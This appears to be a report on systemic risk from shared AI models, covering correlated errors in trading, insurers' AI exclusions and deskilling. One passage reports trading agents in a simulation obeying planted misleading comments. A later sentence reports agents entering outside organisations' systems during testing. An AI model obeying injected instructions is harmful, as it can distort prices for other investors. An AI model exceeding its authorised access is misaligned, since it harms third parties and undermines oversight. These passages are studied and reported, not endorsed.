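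Ross and colleagues acknowledge that the remainder is not all error. If analysts' views contain useful information, good models should react to them, and will react alike. Averaging five answers also removes some of each model's randomness, so single trades would probably correlate less. The 21 pairs are weaker evidence than 21 independent observations, because each model appears in six of them.

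Whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference. Kim and colleagues found evidence that a shared developer makes models' errors more alike, but sample size probably explains much of this apparent conflict. Ross and colleagues list eight models, two from each of four companies, so any seven of them include only three same-company pairs. That is too few to reveal an effect as modest as the one Kim and colleagues found among hundreds of models.

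The results for AI judges are mixed. Models from the same family had less correlated errors than models from different families on one dataset, but more correlated errors on another. Among the strongest judges, the correlation was 0.42 across companies and 0.40 among three of Google's Gemini models. A fund that avoids its competitors' vendor may slightly reduce the error it shares with them, but most of that error will probably remain.

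### A simulated market with good and bad information

Ross and colleagues next had the models trade a single share for 100 rounds. Its true value rose from 100 to 120 a third of the way through and fell to 90 after two thirds. The AI traders in each market all used the same model and received a noisy estimate of the share's value. They traded alongside *noise traders*, who buy and sell at random. Any excess of buying or selling in a round moved the price.

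With all three models tested, the price stayed closer to the true value as the number of AI traders increased. Acting alike helps when every agent correctly sees that a share is too cheap, because their combined buying quickly corrects the price. The weakest model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, left the smallest pricing error, 1.33 against 2.10 for the strongest, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Gemini placed larger orders in response to the same gap between price and true value.

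In another condition, every agent read eight comments in every round, all claiming that the estimate of fair value was 25–30% too high and telling agents to trade on a lower figure. The pricing error now grew with the number of AI traders. When they made up the whole market, it reached five to seven times the error in a market of noise traders alone. Every order had pushed the price towards the true value when the commentary was harmless and mixed, but with the misleading commentary, 68% of Gemini's orders did so, compared with 54% of Claude Haiku 4.5's and 42% of Sonnet's.

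Some of that error was built into the experiment. An agent that obeys the comments will value a share worth 120 at between 92 and 96, and will sell at any higher price. The result shows how much damage a shared false instruction can do once agents accept it, as they might after a rumour or a deliberate attack. We can infer little from it about how often ordinary misleading news would fool them. Each market also contained only one model, so the experiment can't show whether a mix of models would have resisted better. Three models are also too few to establish that more capable traders make markets less stable.

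There are other reasons for caution. Ross and colleagues ran each condition only three or five times, with one share whose true value did not depend on the trading. Their models were small or already old, apart from Sonnet 4.6, which newer models have since overtaken. The most important reason is that a real market would contain traders who had not read the comments or did not believe them. Such a trader could buy a share worth 120 for 94, and would profit if the price recovered. This potential profit is a price signal in favour of thinking differently, but only traders who can wait for the recovery would earn it. A fund that trades with borrowed money may have to sell before then.

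Ross and colleagues recall that automated traders using similar rules helped to briefly wipe out almost $1 trillion of market value in the Flash Crash of May 2010. Cecchetti and colleagues note that flash crashes have so far done limited damage because prices recovered quickly and few institutions suffered, but they worry that AI could bring the same speed to parts of the financial system beyond high-frequency trading.

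### Do people correct the models or copy them?

Traders who form their own opinions offer less protection against shared mistakes if they consult the same models first. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, looked for signs that models influence people's forecasts on Metaculus, a forecasting website. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each gave probabilities for 568 yes-or-no questions that had already been settled. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, which would make the three equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. Spiro cites 0.1 to 0.3 as the usual range between human forecasters.

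The 0.77 correlation probably exaggerates how much the models share mistakes. Spiro measures an error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If two forecasters correctly give every event a 50% chance, both are off by 0.5 in the same direction on each event, so their errors correlate perfectly even though neither misjudged the chances.

Spiro also checked whether human forecasts moved towards the models' forecasts after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. On 179 questions open at the time, they moved slightly closer. But human forecasts also tend to approach the truth as news arrives, and after allowing for this, Spiro found no clear influence from the models.

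This is weak evidence that people ignore the models. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. Its later forecast was the first one recorded after 1 February 2023, when few people can have relied on ChatGPT for long. Metaculus forecasters as a group were also much more accurate than the three models, so they had less reason than an ordinary investor to defer to the models.

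Spiro also found that even before ChatGPT, the human forecasters tended to be wrong on the same topics as the models, presumably because the models had learned from human writing. The comparison covered only five topics, so this may be chance. Cecchetti and colleagues make a similar point about finance, where everyone learns from the same textbooks and four suppliers have more than half of the market for risk-management systems. AI traders would therefore enter a market whose participants already share many errors, so they would add less risk than a comparison with fully independent traders suggests.

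### A freight market that breaks up the crowd

Some markets undo uniform choices without intervention. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) simulated such a market. Every day for 30 days, 50 AI agents acting for firms with goods to send chose among 20 haulage carriers. Each agent ranked three carriers, and its load went to the highest-ranked one with room. If all three were full, the load stayed behind at a cost to the shipper. Carriers that turned loads away raised their prices the next day, and those with spare capacity lowered theirs.

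On the first day, the most popular carrier received between 14 and 37 of the 50 first choices, depending on the run. When Ezaki and colleagues gave the same set of carriers to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all three favoured the same one. The favourite could not carry everyone's goods, so many loads went to other carriers. Its price rose, and agents began to try cheap new carriers with no customer ratings. In one run, the favourite's share of first choices fell from 74% to about 12%. Across runs, the top three carriers drew 79% of first choices on the first day and 42% once the market had settled. They would have drawn 18% if agents had chosen at random.

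Price changes determined how fast this correction happened, but capacity limits caused most of it. When Ezaki and colleagues slowed price adjustment to a fifth of its normal speed, the favourite lost its position more slowly but ended with almost as small a share.

The adjustment raised the average price from 0.53 to 0.96 and halved shippers' gains from shipping. When the platform showed how much room each carrier had left that day, concentration fell by about a third and shippers' gains doubled, largely because fewer loads went unshipped. Dividing the agents among the three AI companies' models had no clear effect, though five runs may have been too few to detect a modest one. Because all the agents used the same prompt template, Ezaki and colleagues regard the agreement on day one as an upper bound. The carriers in the study also set prices by a fixed formula, whereas real ones might cater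 to the agents' preferences.

A shipper that makes the same choice as everyone else soon notices the problem, because its load is refused or it pays more. A fund that buys what everyone else is buying gains at first, because the others' orders raise the value of what it already holds. The loss comes later, and some of it falls on people who never traded. There is also no limit, like the space in a lorry, on how many funds can bid for the same share. Exchanges have circuit breakers that halt trading when prices move too far, but traders can return after the pause with the same models and the same opinion.

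### What financial regulators have done

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* of April 2025 described how a weakness common to widely used models could lead many firms to misjudge the same risks and so misprice credit. It also said AI trading strategies could make firms behave more alike. Cecchetti and colleagues list "model uniformity" among the features of AI that contribute to four of the five main sources of systemic risk. They add that traditional stress tests, which trace what banks owe one another, are not good at capturing a flaw that affects many firms at once.

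In October 2025 the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators for the G20 countries, reported that authorities were still at an early stage in tracking the risks of AI, according to The Star's *AI's growth leaves financial regulators struggling to catch up* (2025). The FSB advised supervisors to watch for reliance on common data or pre-trained models that could cause herding, according to the trade publication A-Team Insight.

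The FSB followed this with 12 "sound practices" for financial firms that adopt AI, which it released for consultation in June 2026 and has since finalized. *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (Freas, Werry and Simon, 2026) describes the consultation version as nonbinding but likely to influence supervisors. The law firm Orrick (2026) notes that the FSB did not design the practices for the risks of frontier models, the most capable ones available, although some would help. *Risks arising from frontier AI models* (Regulation Tomorrow, 2026) reports that the FSB's chair, Andrew Bailey, wrote to G20 finance ministers on 31 August about the risks of frontier AI and growing leverage. Frontier AI and leverage are connected because heavily indebted investors are the first to have to sell when prices fall.

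In Britain, Parliament's Treasury Committee accused the Bank of England of waiting to see what would happen. Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, rejected this in a letter of 1 April 2026, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026). She wrote that financial firms did not yet appear to use generative AI or AI agents in a way that threatened the whole financial system, but that the risk could grow rapidly. The Bank is working with foreign counterparts to simulate when AI trading agents would herd, and may explore whether firms could give those agents goals that take the public interest into account.

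The committee had also asked the government to designate the major AI and cloud companies as critical third parties, which would bring them under financial regulators' oversight. The government had designated none when Breeden wrote. That regime deals mainly with failed or disrupted services, but a model can run without interruption and still give every customer the same wrong valuation.

Cecchetti and colleagues list the existing tools against systemic risk, and none of them makes a firm pay more when its model's errors are more like other firms'. Capital surcharges come closest, since they make certain banks hold more capital because their failure would hurt others. Limits on borrowing reduce forced sales, whatever sets them off. In the example with ten firms, each firm would still pay nothing extra for the 4.5σ² that its tests miss. Cecchetti and colleagues propose adjusting capital requirements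 for AI and making both its providers and its users bear an appropriate share of the risk. The EU's financial-stability authorities could not impose this on AI developers, which are not financial institutions and are mostly based outside the EU.

A Pigouvian tax on common error would require a figure for each firm's contribution to it. Ross and colleagues suggest auditing whole populations of models for correlation. No firm can do this alone, but a supervisor could give every firm's model the same scenarios and compare the answers. Deciding what to tax would be harder. Models that agreed on sound information improved prices in the simulated market, so a tax on similarity alone would penalise firms for being right together. The supervisor would have to tax shared mistakes, which it can identify only in scenarios where it knows the correct answer.

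## Insurers that exclude losses caused by AI

An insurer that covers a thousand firms using the same model pays for all their mistakes, including the ones they make together, whereas a trading fund pays nothing extra for errors it shares with its competitors. Markets usually turn uncertain harms into regular costs through insurance, with riskier firms paying higher premiums. If insurers refuse to cover AI, markets may lose their most direct way of pricing some of the harms it causes.

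### What a pool can absorb

Suppose an insurer sells 10,000 policies, and each policyholder has a 1% chance of causing a $100,000 loss each year. The insurer pays an average of 100 claims a year, which comes to $10 million, or $1,000 per policy. If the losses are independent, the number of claims has a standard deviation of √(10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 10, so the total payout has a standard deviation of about $1 million. With $4 million in reserve on top of its premiums, the insurer would run out of money in fewer than one year in 10,000.

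Now suppose all the policyholders use the same AI model, and each year there is a 1% chance of a fault that costs every one of them $100,000. The insurer's average annual bill is still $10 million, but it pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other, so it needs $990 million on top of its premiums. If investors want an extra 5% a year for risking that capital, each $1,000 policy costs another $4,950 to provide, compared with another $20 when losses are independent.

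Real policyholders lie somewhere between these cases, since models from different companies tend to err together. In a pool this large, even a correlation of 0.01 between any two policyholders' losses raises the standard deviation of the total from $1 million to $10 million.

Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said the industry could handle a single loss of $400 million, but not 1,000 or 10,000 claims caused by one AI provider's error. The Decoder reported his remark in *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*, which relays a 2025 Financial Times report.

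### Permission to exclude

According to that report, AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators to let them exclude AI risks from companies' policies. National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers* quotes Berkley's especially broad wording, which bars claims that arise from "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development" of AI. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, points out that a defendant could therefore lose its cover merely because the plaintiff mentioned AI. Plaintiffs who want an insurer to pay them would then have a reason to leave AI out of the complaint, which would make harms from AI harder to count.

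In January 2026 Verisk, whose Insurance Services Office writes standard wording for much of the American industry, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. They apply to general liability policies, which pay when a business injures outsiders or damages their property. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes the three forms. One excludes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation. Another excludes only personal and advertising injury. The third excludes bodily injury and property damage from the part of the policy that covers products and completed work.

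In April The Information, a technology news site, reported that state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI. Florida, Connecticut and Maryland approved the most, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* reports that by the middle of the year insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies in 49 states.

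These figures count permissions, which insurers have so far used little. Bloomberg Law describes the rollout as limited. AIG and Chubb can both use Verisk's exclusions, but according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, AIG adopts the standard forms automatically, so its filings are little guide to its plans. In December, Stewarts' *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026) noted that such AI exclusions had not yet spread widely to cyber policies.

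A CSIS table of 14 AI-related perils and eight types of policy marks 90 of its 112 cells as excluded. CSIS uses it to illustrate insurers' retreat from covering AI losses, but a firm needs only one policy to cover each peril, and employment policies aren't expected to cover patent infringement. The table also draws on work that Aon published in 2023, before insurers introduced the AI exclusions, so it can't show what those exclusions changed.

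The exclusions may still spread. Verisk is considering an exclusion for AI agents. In October Marsh, the largest insurance broker, wrote to leading insurers that excluding AI would be a backward step, and said it would advise clients to look for cover elsewhere. *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) quotes Marsh's chief executive, John Doyle, warning of "real confusion and uncertainty". Marsh negotiates for buyers, so it has a commercial interest in broad cover.

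### What makes generative AI hard to insure

Insurers often assess a new risk by nine criteria that Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, set out in 1982. Under the five actuarial criteria, losses should occur at random and often enough to estimate, the average loss should be moderate, the insurer should be able to bear the largest possible loss, and the customer shouldn't know much more about the risk than the insurer. Under the two market criteria, premiums must cover the cost and remain affordable, and customers must find the limits on cover acceptable. The last two criteria are that the insurance is consistent with public policy and with the law.

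In October 2025 the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's international think tank, judged that generative AI violates three of the nine criteria for insurability. *Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025), the association's own summary, lists these as the average loss, the largest possible loss and unequal information. CSIS gives the same list in one passage but replaces the average loss with loss frequency in another. In the full report, the association expects AI losses to become frequent enough to estimate in the medium term. By CSIS's count, five other criteria pose some difficulty and one poses almost none. The Geneva Association calls its ratings subjective and offers them as a basis for discussion.

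The largest possible loss depends on how many claims a single shared cause could produce. For the average loss, CSIS cites amounts from the 812 Canadian dollars that Air Canada owed after its chatbot misinformed a customer to the $1.5 billion that the AI developer Anthropic agreed to pay in a copyright settlement. It also cites a $25 million fraud against the engineering firm Arup and a $110 million defamation claim against Google. These are four different kinds of event, and an insurer could price each separately once it had enough cases, so the wide range is less alarming than it looks.

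Unequal information is harder to overcome. Suppose half of an insurer's customers expect AI losses of $500 a year, half expect $1,500, and the insurer can't tell them apart. A premium of $1,000 covers the average loss, but customers who expect to lose $500 would be paying twice that and may leave. If they all leave, the insurer has to charge $1,500. Economists call this *adverse selection*. In the association's survey of 600 people who buy insurance for companies, interest was highest among firms that had already suffered severe AI failures, as adverse selection would predict. Insurers also face *moral hazard*, since a firm may take less care once someone else pays for its losses.

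Insurers know little about how their customers use AI. CSIS quotes a 2025 survey of 144 people in the Lloyd's of London market, whose answers were mostly based on opinion because insurers collect little data on the subject. More than 90% of firms in the Geneva Association's survey wanted cover for generative AI, so lack of demand doesn't seem to be the obstacle to offering it. Over two thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for it, though the association advises caution about that answer.

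### Policies written for AI

Some insurers have begun to sell cover designed for AI. Since 2018, Munich Re has offered a policy that pays up to $50 million if a particular system exceeds an error rate agreed with the customer. Armilla, backed by two Lloyd's syndicates, covers false outputs and other failures up to $25 million. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up co-founded by a former Anthropic employee, offers up to $50 million of cover to firms whose agents meet its safety standard and undergo outside tests every quarter. These insurers examine the system before they set the terms, so a safer system can cost less to insure.

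The policies have gaps. AXA XL's extension to its cyber insurance covers firms that build or run their own generative models, but not those that use a service such as ChatGPT. Bloomberg Law warns that some policies cover only a named model used for its declared purpose, and that others exclude systems the customer can't explain, which describes most language models. National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks* reports that the insurer Cowbell plans to start selling a policy in January 2027 to small and medium-sized American businesses that use agents. The policy could pay claims from outsiders over injury or discrimination.

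The largest developers can't buy nearly as much insurance as they might need. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, a fifth of what Anthropic agreed to pay in its settlement. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, told the Wall Street Journal that cover in the billions does not exist, in an article reprinted by the Hindustan Times.

### Does an exclusion remove a price?

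Exclusion might leave AI risk unpriced. It might also signal the risk, because an uninsured firm has to bear the loss itself or use less AI. The following example compares these possibilities for a policyholder with a 1% chance of causing outsiders a $100,000 loss, for which it would be liable. A check on its AI system would cost $400 a year and prevent the loss. The check is worth buying because the expected harm is $1,000. The table shows how much the check saves the firm, before subtracting its cost.

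| Firm's insurance | Firm can pay $100,000 | Firm can pay only $20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Covered, with a fixed premium | $0 | $0 |
| Covered, with a premium based on its care | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Excluded | $1,000 | $200 |

Most firms today are probably in the top row. Aon estimates that over 90% of the AI risk that insurers carry is "silent", meaning the policy neither includes nor excludes it. In February 2026 the broker Lockton Re wrote that general liability insurers did not model or price AI risks, so the premium is much the same whether or not a firm checks its AI. For a firm that can pay its debts, an exclusion would therefore restore the incentive to check its AI that silent cover had removed.

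For the poorer firm, exclusion is much less useful. The firm still has no reason to buy the check, and a victim who used to receive $100,000 now gets $20,000. The firm also wouldn't choose the cover in the middle row, because the check and the policy would cost it at least $400 a year, while going without both has an expected cost of only $200. This is Shavell's judgment-proof problem, and better pricing by insurers can't solve it as long as cover is voluntary.

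An exclusion is also a crude signal because it applies equally to careful and careless firms, whereas a premium can fall when a firm adds a check. Some firms may not notice an exclusion at all. More than 60% of the medium and large firms in the Geneva Association's survey believed that their existing policies covered generative AI.

The signal may also reach the wrong firm. OpenAI's standard business terms cap its liability to a customer at the previous twelve months' fees, except for intellectual property claims, and other developers have comparable terms. If a fault in a model makes a business liable to outsiders, the business bears most of the cost but can't repair the model. It can switch suppliers, but only a handful of companies make frontier models.

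Insurers have barely used the exclusions, so there is little evidence yet of how firms respond to them. CSIS argues that for many American businesses, an activity they can't insure is effectively prohibited. When sanctions cut off tankers carrying Iranian oil from liability insurance in 2012, Iran's exports plummeted because nearly all major oil terminals refuse to let an uninsured ship dock. Companies face no such check before they start using a chatbot, although some business customers ask their suppliers for proof of cover.

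### Victims without a claim

Liability insurance pays only what the policyholder legally owes. If a hiring model rejects a good applicant because of an unusual career, the applicant usually has no legal claim, so no policy pays. Every cell in the table would be $0 for such victims. The premium would not reflect this harm even if the insurer could observe every decision the model made.

Existing policies are more useful to people who do have a claim. Jones Day's *"A-Eye" On Coverage* (2026) notes that discrimination by a hiring tool may fall under an employer's insurance for employment disputes. But a policy that doesn't mention a risk won't necessarily cover it. In February 2026 a Delaware judge ruled that more than 20 of Meta's insurers had no duty to defend it against thousands of claims that its social media had addicted users.

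Victims can also insure themselves. In 2026 several AI developers disclosed that agents had entered outside organisations' computer systems during testing. Stewarts, a British law firm, thinks a victim's own cyber policy could pay, because such policies typically cover unauthorised access by a person or a program. The cyber policy of the agent's operator may not pay for an attack on someone else, and the operator's cover for professional errors generally requires a wrongful act by the operator.

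A victim with its own insurance policy can recover its losses without proving who was at fault. But the cost first appears in the premiums of organisations at risk of attack. The developer pays only if the victim or its insurer has a claim against it and pursues that claim.

### Stricter liability and compulsory cover

One way to put the cost on developers is strict liability, under which a firm pays for the harm it causes even if it took due care. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed it for AI. A strictly liable firm has to count the harm that remains despite due care when it decides how much work to delegate, which negligence does not require. Strict liability would also help people who can identify the system that hurt them but can't prove carelessness. British law mostly does not treat AI as a product, so an injured person has to prove negligence against a standard that the industry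 has not yet settled. Self-driving cars are an exception, because a 2024 act makes their manufacturers strictly liable.

Strangers have no contract with the developer, so the limits in its terms of business would not bind them. If they could sue the developer directly, the cost would fall on the firm best able to repair the model. However, stricter liability increases what insurers could owe, which gives them another reason to exclude AI. It also doesn't help people not yet born, victims who can't trace the harm, or victims of a firm that can't pay, such as one that has $20,000 and owes $100,000.

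Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, has called on governments to make AI companies buy liability insurance, as nuclear operators must. Massachusetts introduced a similar requirement for motorists in 1927. Compulsory cover would move the poorer firm into the middle row of the table, where the check saves it $1,000. But this works only if insurers sell enough cover. If the required amount were far above $50 million, few specialist insurers could provide it, and the rule would keep firms out of the market instead of pricing the risk.

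The premium also has to depend on how careful the firm is. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, an essay on the OECD's AI website, recommends cyber insurance as a model because insurers ask about security and give discounts for good practice. The essay gives no figures showing that losses fell. CSIS cites a less favourable 2025 study by the legal scholar Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity researcher Josephine Wolff, who concluded that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, enforced their security requirements inconsistently, and arguably helped to finance extortion by reimbursing ransoms.

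### Better information for insurers

Schwarcz and Wolff want regulators to require standard reports of AI incidents. Writers from AIUC, Aon, Anthropic, OpenAI and other organisations have proposed a voluntary, anonymous database, modelled on the one American pilots use to report near misses. CSIS recommends voluntary reports for routine incidents and compulsory ones for severe incidents in healthcare and critical infrastructure. Such records would help insurers estimate the size and frequency of losses. They could also include harms to people with no claim, which do not appear in insurers' own files. They would be less useful for predicting a single fault that affects thousands of firms, because such disasters are rare and there are few past cases to learn from.

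To reduce unequal information, CSIS favours licensed organisations that check AI systems against a published standard. The non-profit Fathom developed this scheme and funded the CSIS paper. Connecticut has authorised a voluntary pilot with up to five such organisations from July 2027. Weil objects that developers would choose and pay their own checkers, as issuers of securities chose and paid credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. CSIS replies that the state would license the checkers, and that bills in Connecticut and Ohio bar checkers' staff from owning shares in the companies they check. The ban on owning shares removes one conflict of interest, but a checker would still depend on those companies for its fees.

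The scheme could also make claims harder to win. Under Ohio's bill, which was still in committee in August 2026, a verified system would be presumed not liable for the harms that the check covered. To overcome that presumption, a victim would need clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct, misrepresentation to the checker or concealment of later risks. Insurers might then cover AI more readily because they would expect to pay fewer victims.

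### A public backstop

Better information does not provide the $990 million needed to cover a shared fault. CSIS recommends that Congress prepare a federal backstop modeled on the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which made commercial nuclear power insurable. Under that act, each nuclear operator carries its own insurance, all operators contribute to a second layer after a large accident, and the government backs both layers. The group that proposed the incident database has sketched an AI version with about $500 million of private cover and an industry fund in the low tens of billions of dollars.

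CSIS acknowledges that the comparison has limits. The United States has roughly a hundred commercial reactors in known places under one regulator, while businesses have connected AI models to millions of processes. The law would also have to define an AI catastrophe precisely enough to avoid long disputes. Merck and its insurers, for example, fought over whether a war exclusion applied to a 2017 cyberattack, and did not settle the $1.4 billion case until 2024.

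Insurance law specialists Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey doubt that AI poses an insurability crisis. They argued in May 2026 that existing policies pay some AI claims and that a dedicated market will develop, as one did for cyber risks. New policies from Munich Re, AIUC and Cowbell support their argument. But cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and AI systems may share faults more widely than separate companies' computer networks do.

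A free government backstop would also lower the price of using AI. In the pool with a 1% chance of a $1 billion loss, suppose the government promises to pay everything above $100 million. The insurer's average annual bill falls from $10 million to $1 million, and the premium needed to cover it falls from $1,000 to $100. Taxpayers cover the other $9 million a year on average. An industry fund would leave more of the cost with developers, but if twenty of them contributed equally, the one whose model failed would pay only a twentieth of the loss above $100 million. The government could keep the full expected loss in the price by charging $900 per policy for the backstop. To set that charge, it would need an estimate of the chance of a shared failure, which private insurers don't yet have.

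## Doctors and programmers who lose or never gain a skill

When an AI system fails, the damage depends partly on whether people can still do the work themselves. *Deskilling* is losing an ability, or never acquiring it, because a machine does the work that would have exercised it. A doctor who relies on software to point out growths in the bowel may get worse at spotting them unaided. A young programmer who has always let AI write her code may never learn to find the faults in it. The doctor could probably regain the skill with practice, but the programmer would have to learn it for the first time.

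Anthropic reports that some of its employees worry about losing the deeper skills they need to write and criticise code, and *Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology* surveyed lung specialists on how they see the risk of deskilling. Such answers don't show whether anyone has become worse at the job, which researchers can find out only by measuring how people perform without the AI.

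### Polish doctors on the days without AI

During a colonoscopy, a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and removes them. The standard measure of performance is the detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Higher rates are associated with better cancer prevention.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 to mark suspected growths on the screen. The centres belonged to a trial in which the AI ran on some days and not on others, so the study could compare examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. It left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the AI arrived, when the doctors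 were still getting used to it.

The 19 doctors averaged almost 28 years' experience, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before the AI arrived, they found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations, or 28.4%. Afterwards, they found them in 145 of 648 examinations done without AI, or 22.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

On days with AI, the adenoma detection rate was 25.3%. A hospital that compared only days with and without AI would conclude that AI had raised detection by three percentage points, even though its doctors had found adenomas more often before they had any AI. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the gains in earlier randomised trials of such systems came partly from the same decline in doctors' unaided detection.

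The fall may have other causes. On 1 January 2022 Poland suspended its screening programme, and the centres used the freed capacity to see patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors were seeing different patients and may have had less time for each. The later patients were slightly younger, and doctors found adenomas in 15% of patients under 60, compared with 36% of older ones. Adjusting for age and sex did not shrink the estimated effect, but the researchers did not know why more than a third of the patients had come, or how long the doctors spent looking.

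Chance may also have played a part. The fall was largest at the two centres with the highest starting rates, as one would expect if those rates had been high by luck. It was also concentrated among the five women, whose rate went from 37.5% to 22.4%. The 14 men went from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change too small to distinguish from chance. The doctors found advanced adenomas, the most dangerous kind, about as often as before. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, lists seasonal variation as another possible explanation. The review found no other study with direct evidence that doctors' skills decline after they use AI.

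### Norwegian doctors after the AI was gone

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, 2026). Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows the share of examinations in which they found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, a rough substitute for the adenoma rate.

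| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate changed significantly between the first period and the last. The apparent improvement among the less experienced doctors almost disappeared when Pedersen and colleagues accounted for differences between individual doctors.

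Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors still had AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had given it up, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect fades once the AI is gone. In that case, the Polish doctors had stopped looking as carefully but hadn't lost the ability. An earlier experiment is consistent with this: doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance across the screen when the AI was on. This is only partly reassuring, because a hospital that keeps its AI is in the same position as the Polish centres.

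The Norwegian trial also has weaknesses as a test of deskilling. Its experienced doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may have paid the AI little attention, and people can't become dependent on a tool they ignore. Three of the seven less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last period. A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues also found that detection without AI did not decline, which an editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called a reassuring signal. But Pedersen and colleagues point out that doctors may improve over such a period regardless of how AI affects their skills, a problem their own trial shares.

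The evidence that experts permanently lose skill is weak, but there is better evidence that people learn less when AI does the work for them.

### Programmers who let AI write the code

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin of Anthropic gave 52 programmers two tasks that required Trio, a package of ready-made code for running several operations at once that none of them had used before. Half, chosen at random, had an AI assistant that could write correct code for both tasks. Everyone could search the web and had up to 35 minutes, then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

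According to Anthropic, the AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without AI averaged 67%, but the paper reports a smaller gap of 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The gap in scores was widest on questions about finding errors in code. During the tasks, the typical programmer without AI ran into three errors and had to resolve them alone, while the typical programmer with AI ran into one.

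Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the AI group and sorted its members by how they had used the assistant.

| Use of the assistant | People | Quiz score | Minutes taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Asked a few questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check the code | 4 | 24% | 31 |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 |
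| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 86% | 24 |

The programmers who asked only about concepts took just two and a half minutes longer than those who delegated everything, and they scored far higher. But the groups are tiny, and the programmers chose their own approach. Those who asked for explanations may already have been more curious or more able, so the table can't show that the same habits would help everybody.

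Anthropic describes the participants as mostly junior, but more than half had at least seven years of coding experience. The experiment shows that people who already know how to program learn less about a new tool when they use AI. A quiz taken within the hour can't show whether beginners who rely on AI fail to learn programming itself. The participants were also paid a flat fee and told to work as fast as possible, and they had no job in which they would need Trio again.

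Other experiments, reviewed in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), suggest that the effect depends on what people ask for. In trials by Liu and colleagues with 1,222 participants, AI help improved immediate performance but lowered later unaided performance, mostly among people who asked for solutions instead of hints. Contractor and Reyes found the opposite overall effect. Among their 211 participants, access to an assistant raised scores on a later unaided test by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. The people who gained had mainly used the assistant to explain things, while those who used it to generate text lost their advantage once they no longer had it. AI can evidently teach as well as replace practice, and which it does depends largely on whether the user has the time and a reason to learn.

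### Why pay and profits miss the loss

Employers often provide neither. In the Trio experiment, everyone with AI finished the second task in time, while four of the 26 programmers without it did not. A manager who saw only the finished code would have preferred the AI group. The difference in understanding would have become apparent later, when somebody had to repair the code without help.

Even a manager who foresees this may not pay to prevent it. *Human Capital* (1964), by the economist Gary Becker, contains the standard analysis. Suppose a year of training costs a law firm 30 in senior lawyers' time and lets a graduate produce 50 more over her later career, at that firm or any other. Competitors will offer her up to 50 more in pay. The firm that trained her must match their offers or lose her, so it recovers none of the 30 it spent.

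Becker answered that the trainee pays, by accepting a low wage while she learns. If her routine work during the year is worth 40, the firm can pay her 10 and break even. She will accept, even if an unskilled job elsewhere pays 15, because she expects to earn 50 later.

Now suppose AI takes over most of the routine work, so her work is worth only 20. The firm breaks even only if she pays it 10 for the year. A graduate without savings can't pay that, and a bank can't repossess her skill if she defaults on a loan. She takes the job at 15. Training her would have produced 20 − 30 + 50 = 40, so society loses 25. The firm's accounts look better than if it had trained her at a loss, and nobody's accounts show the skill she never acquired.

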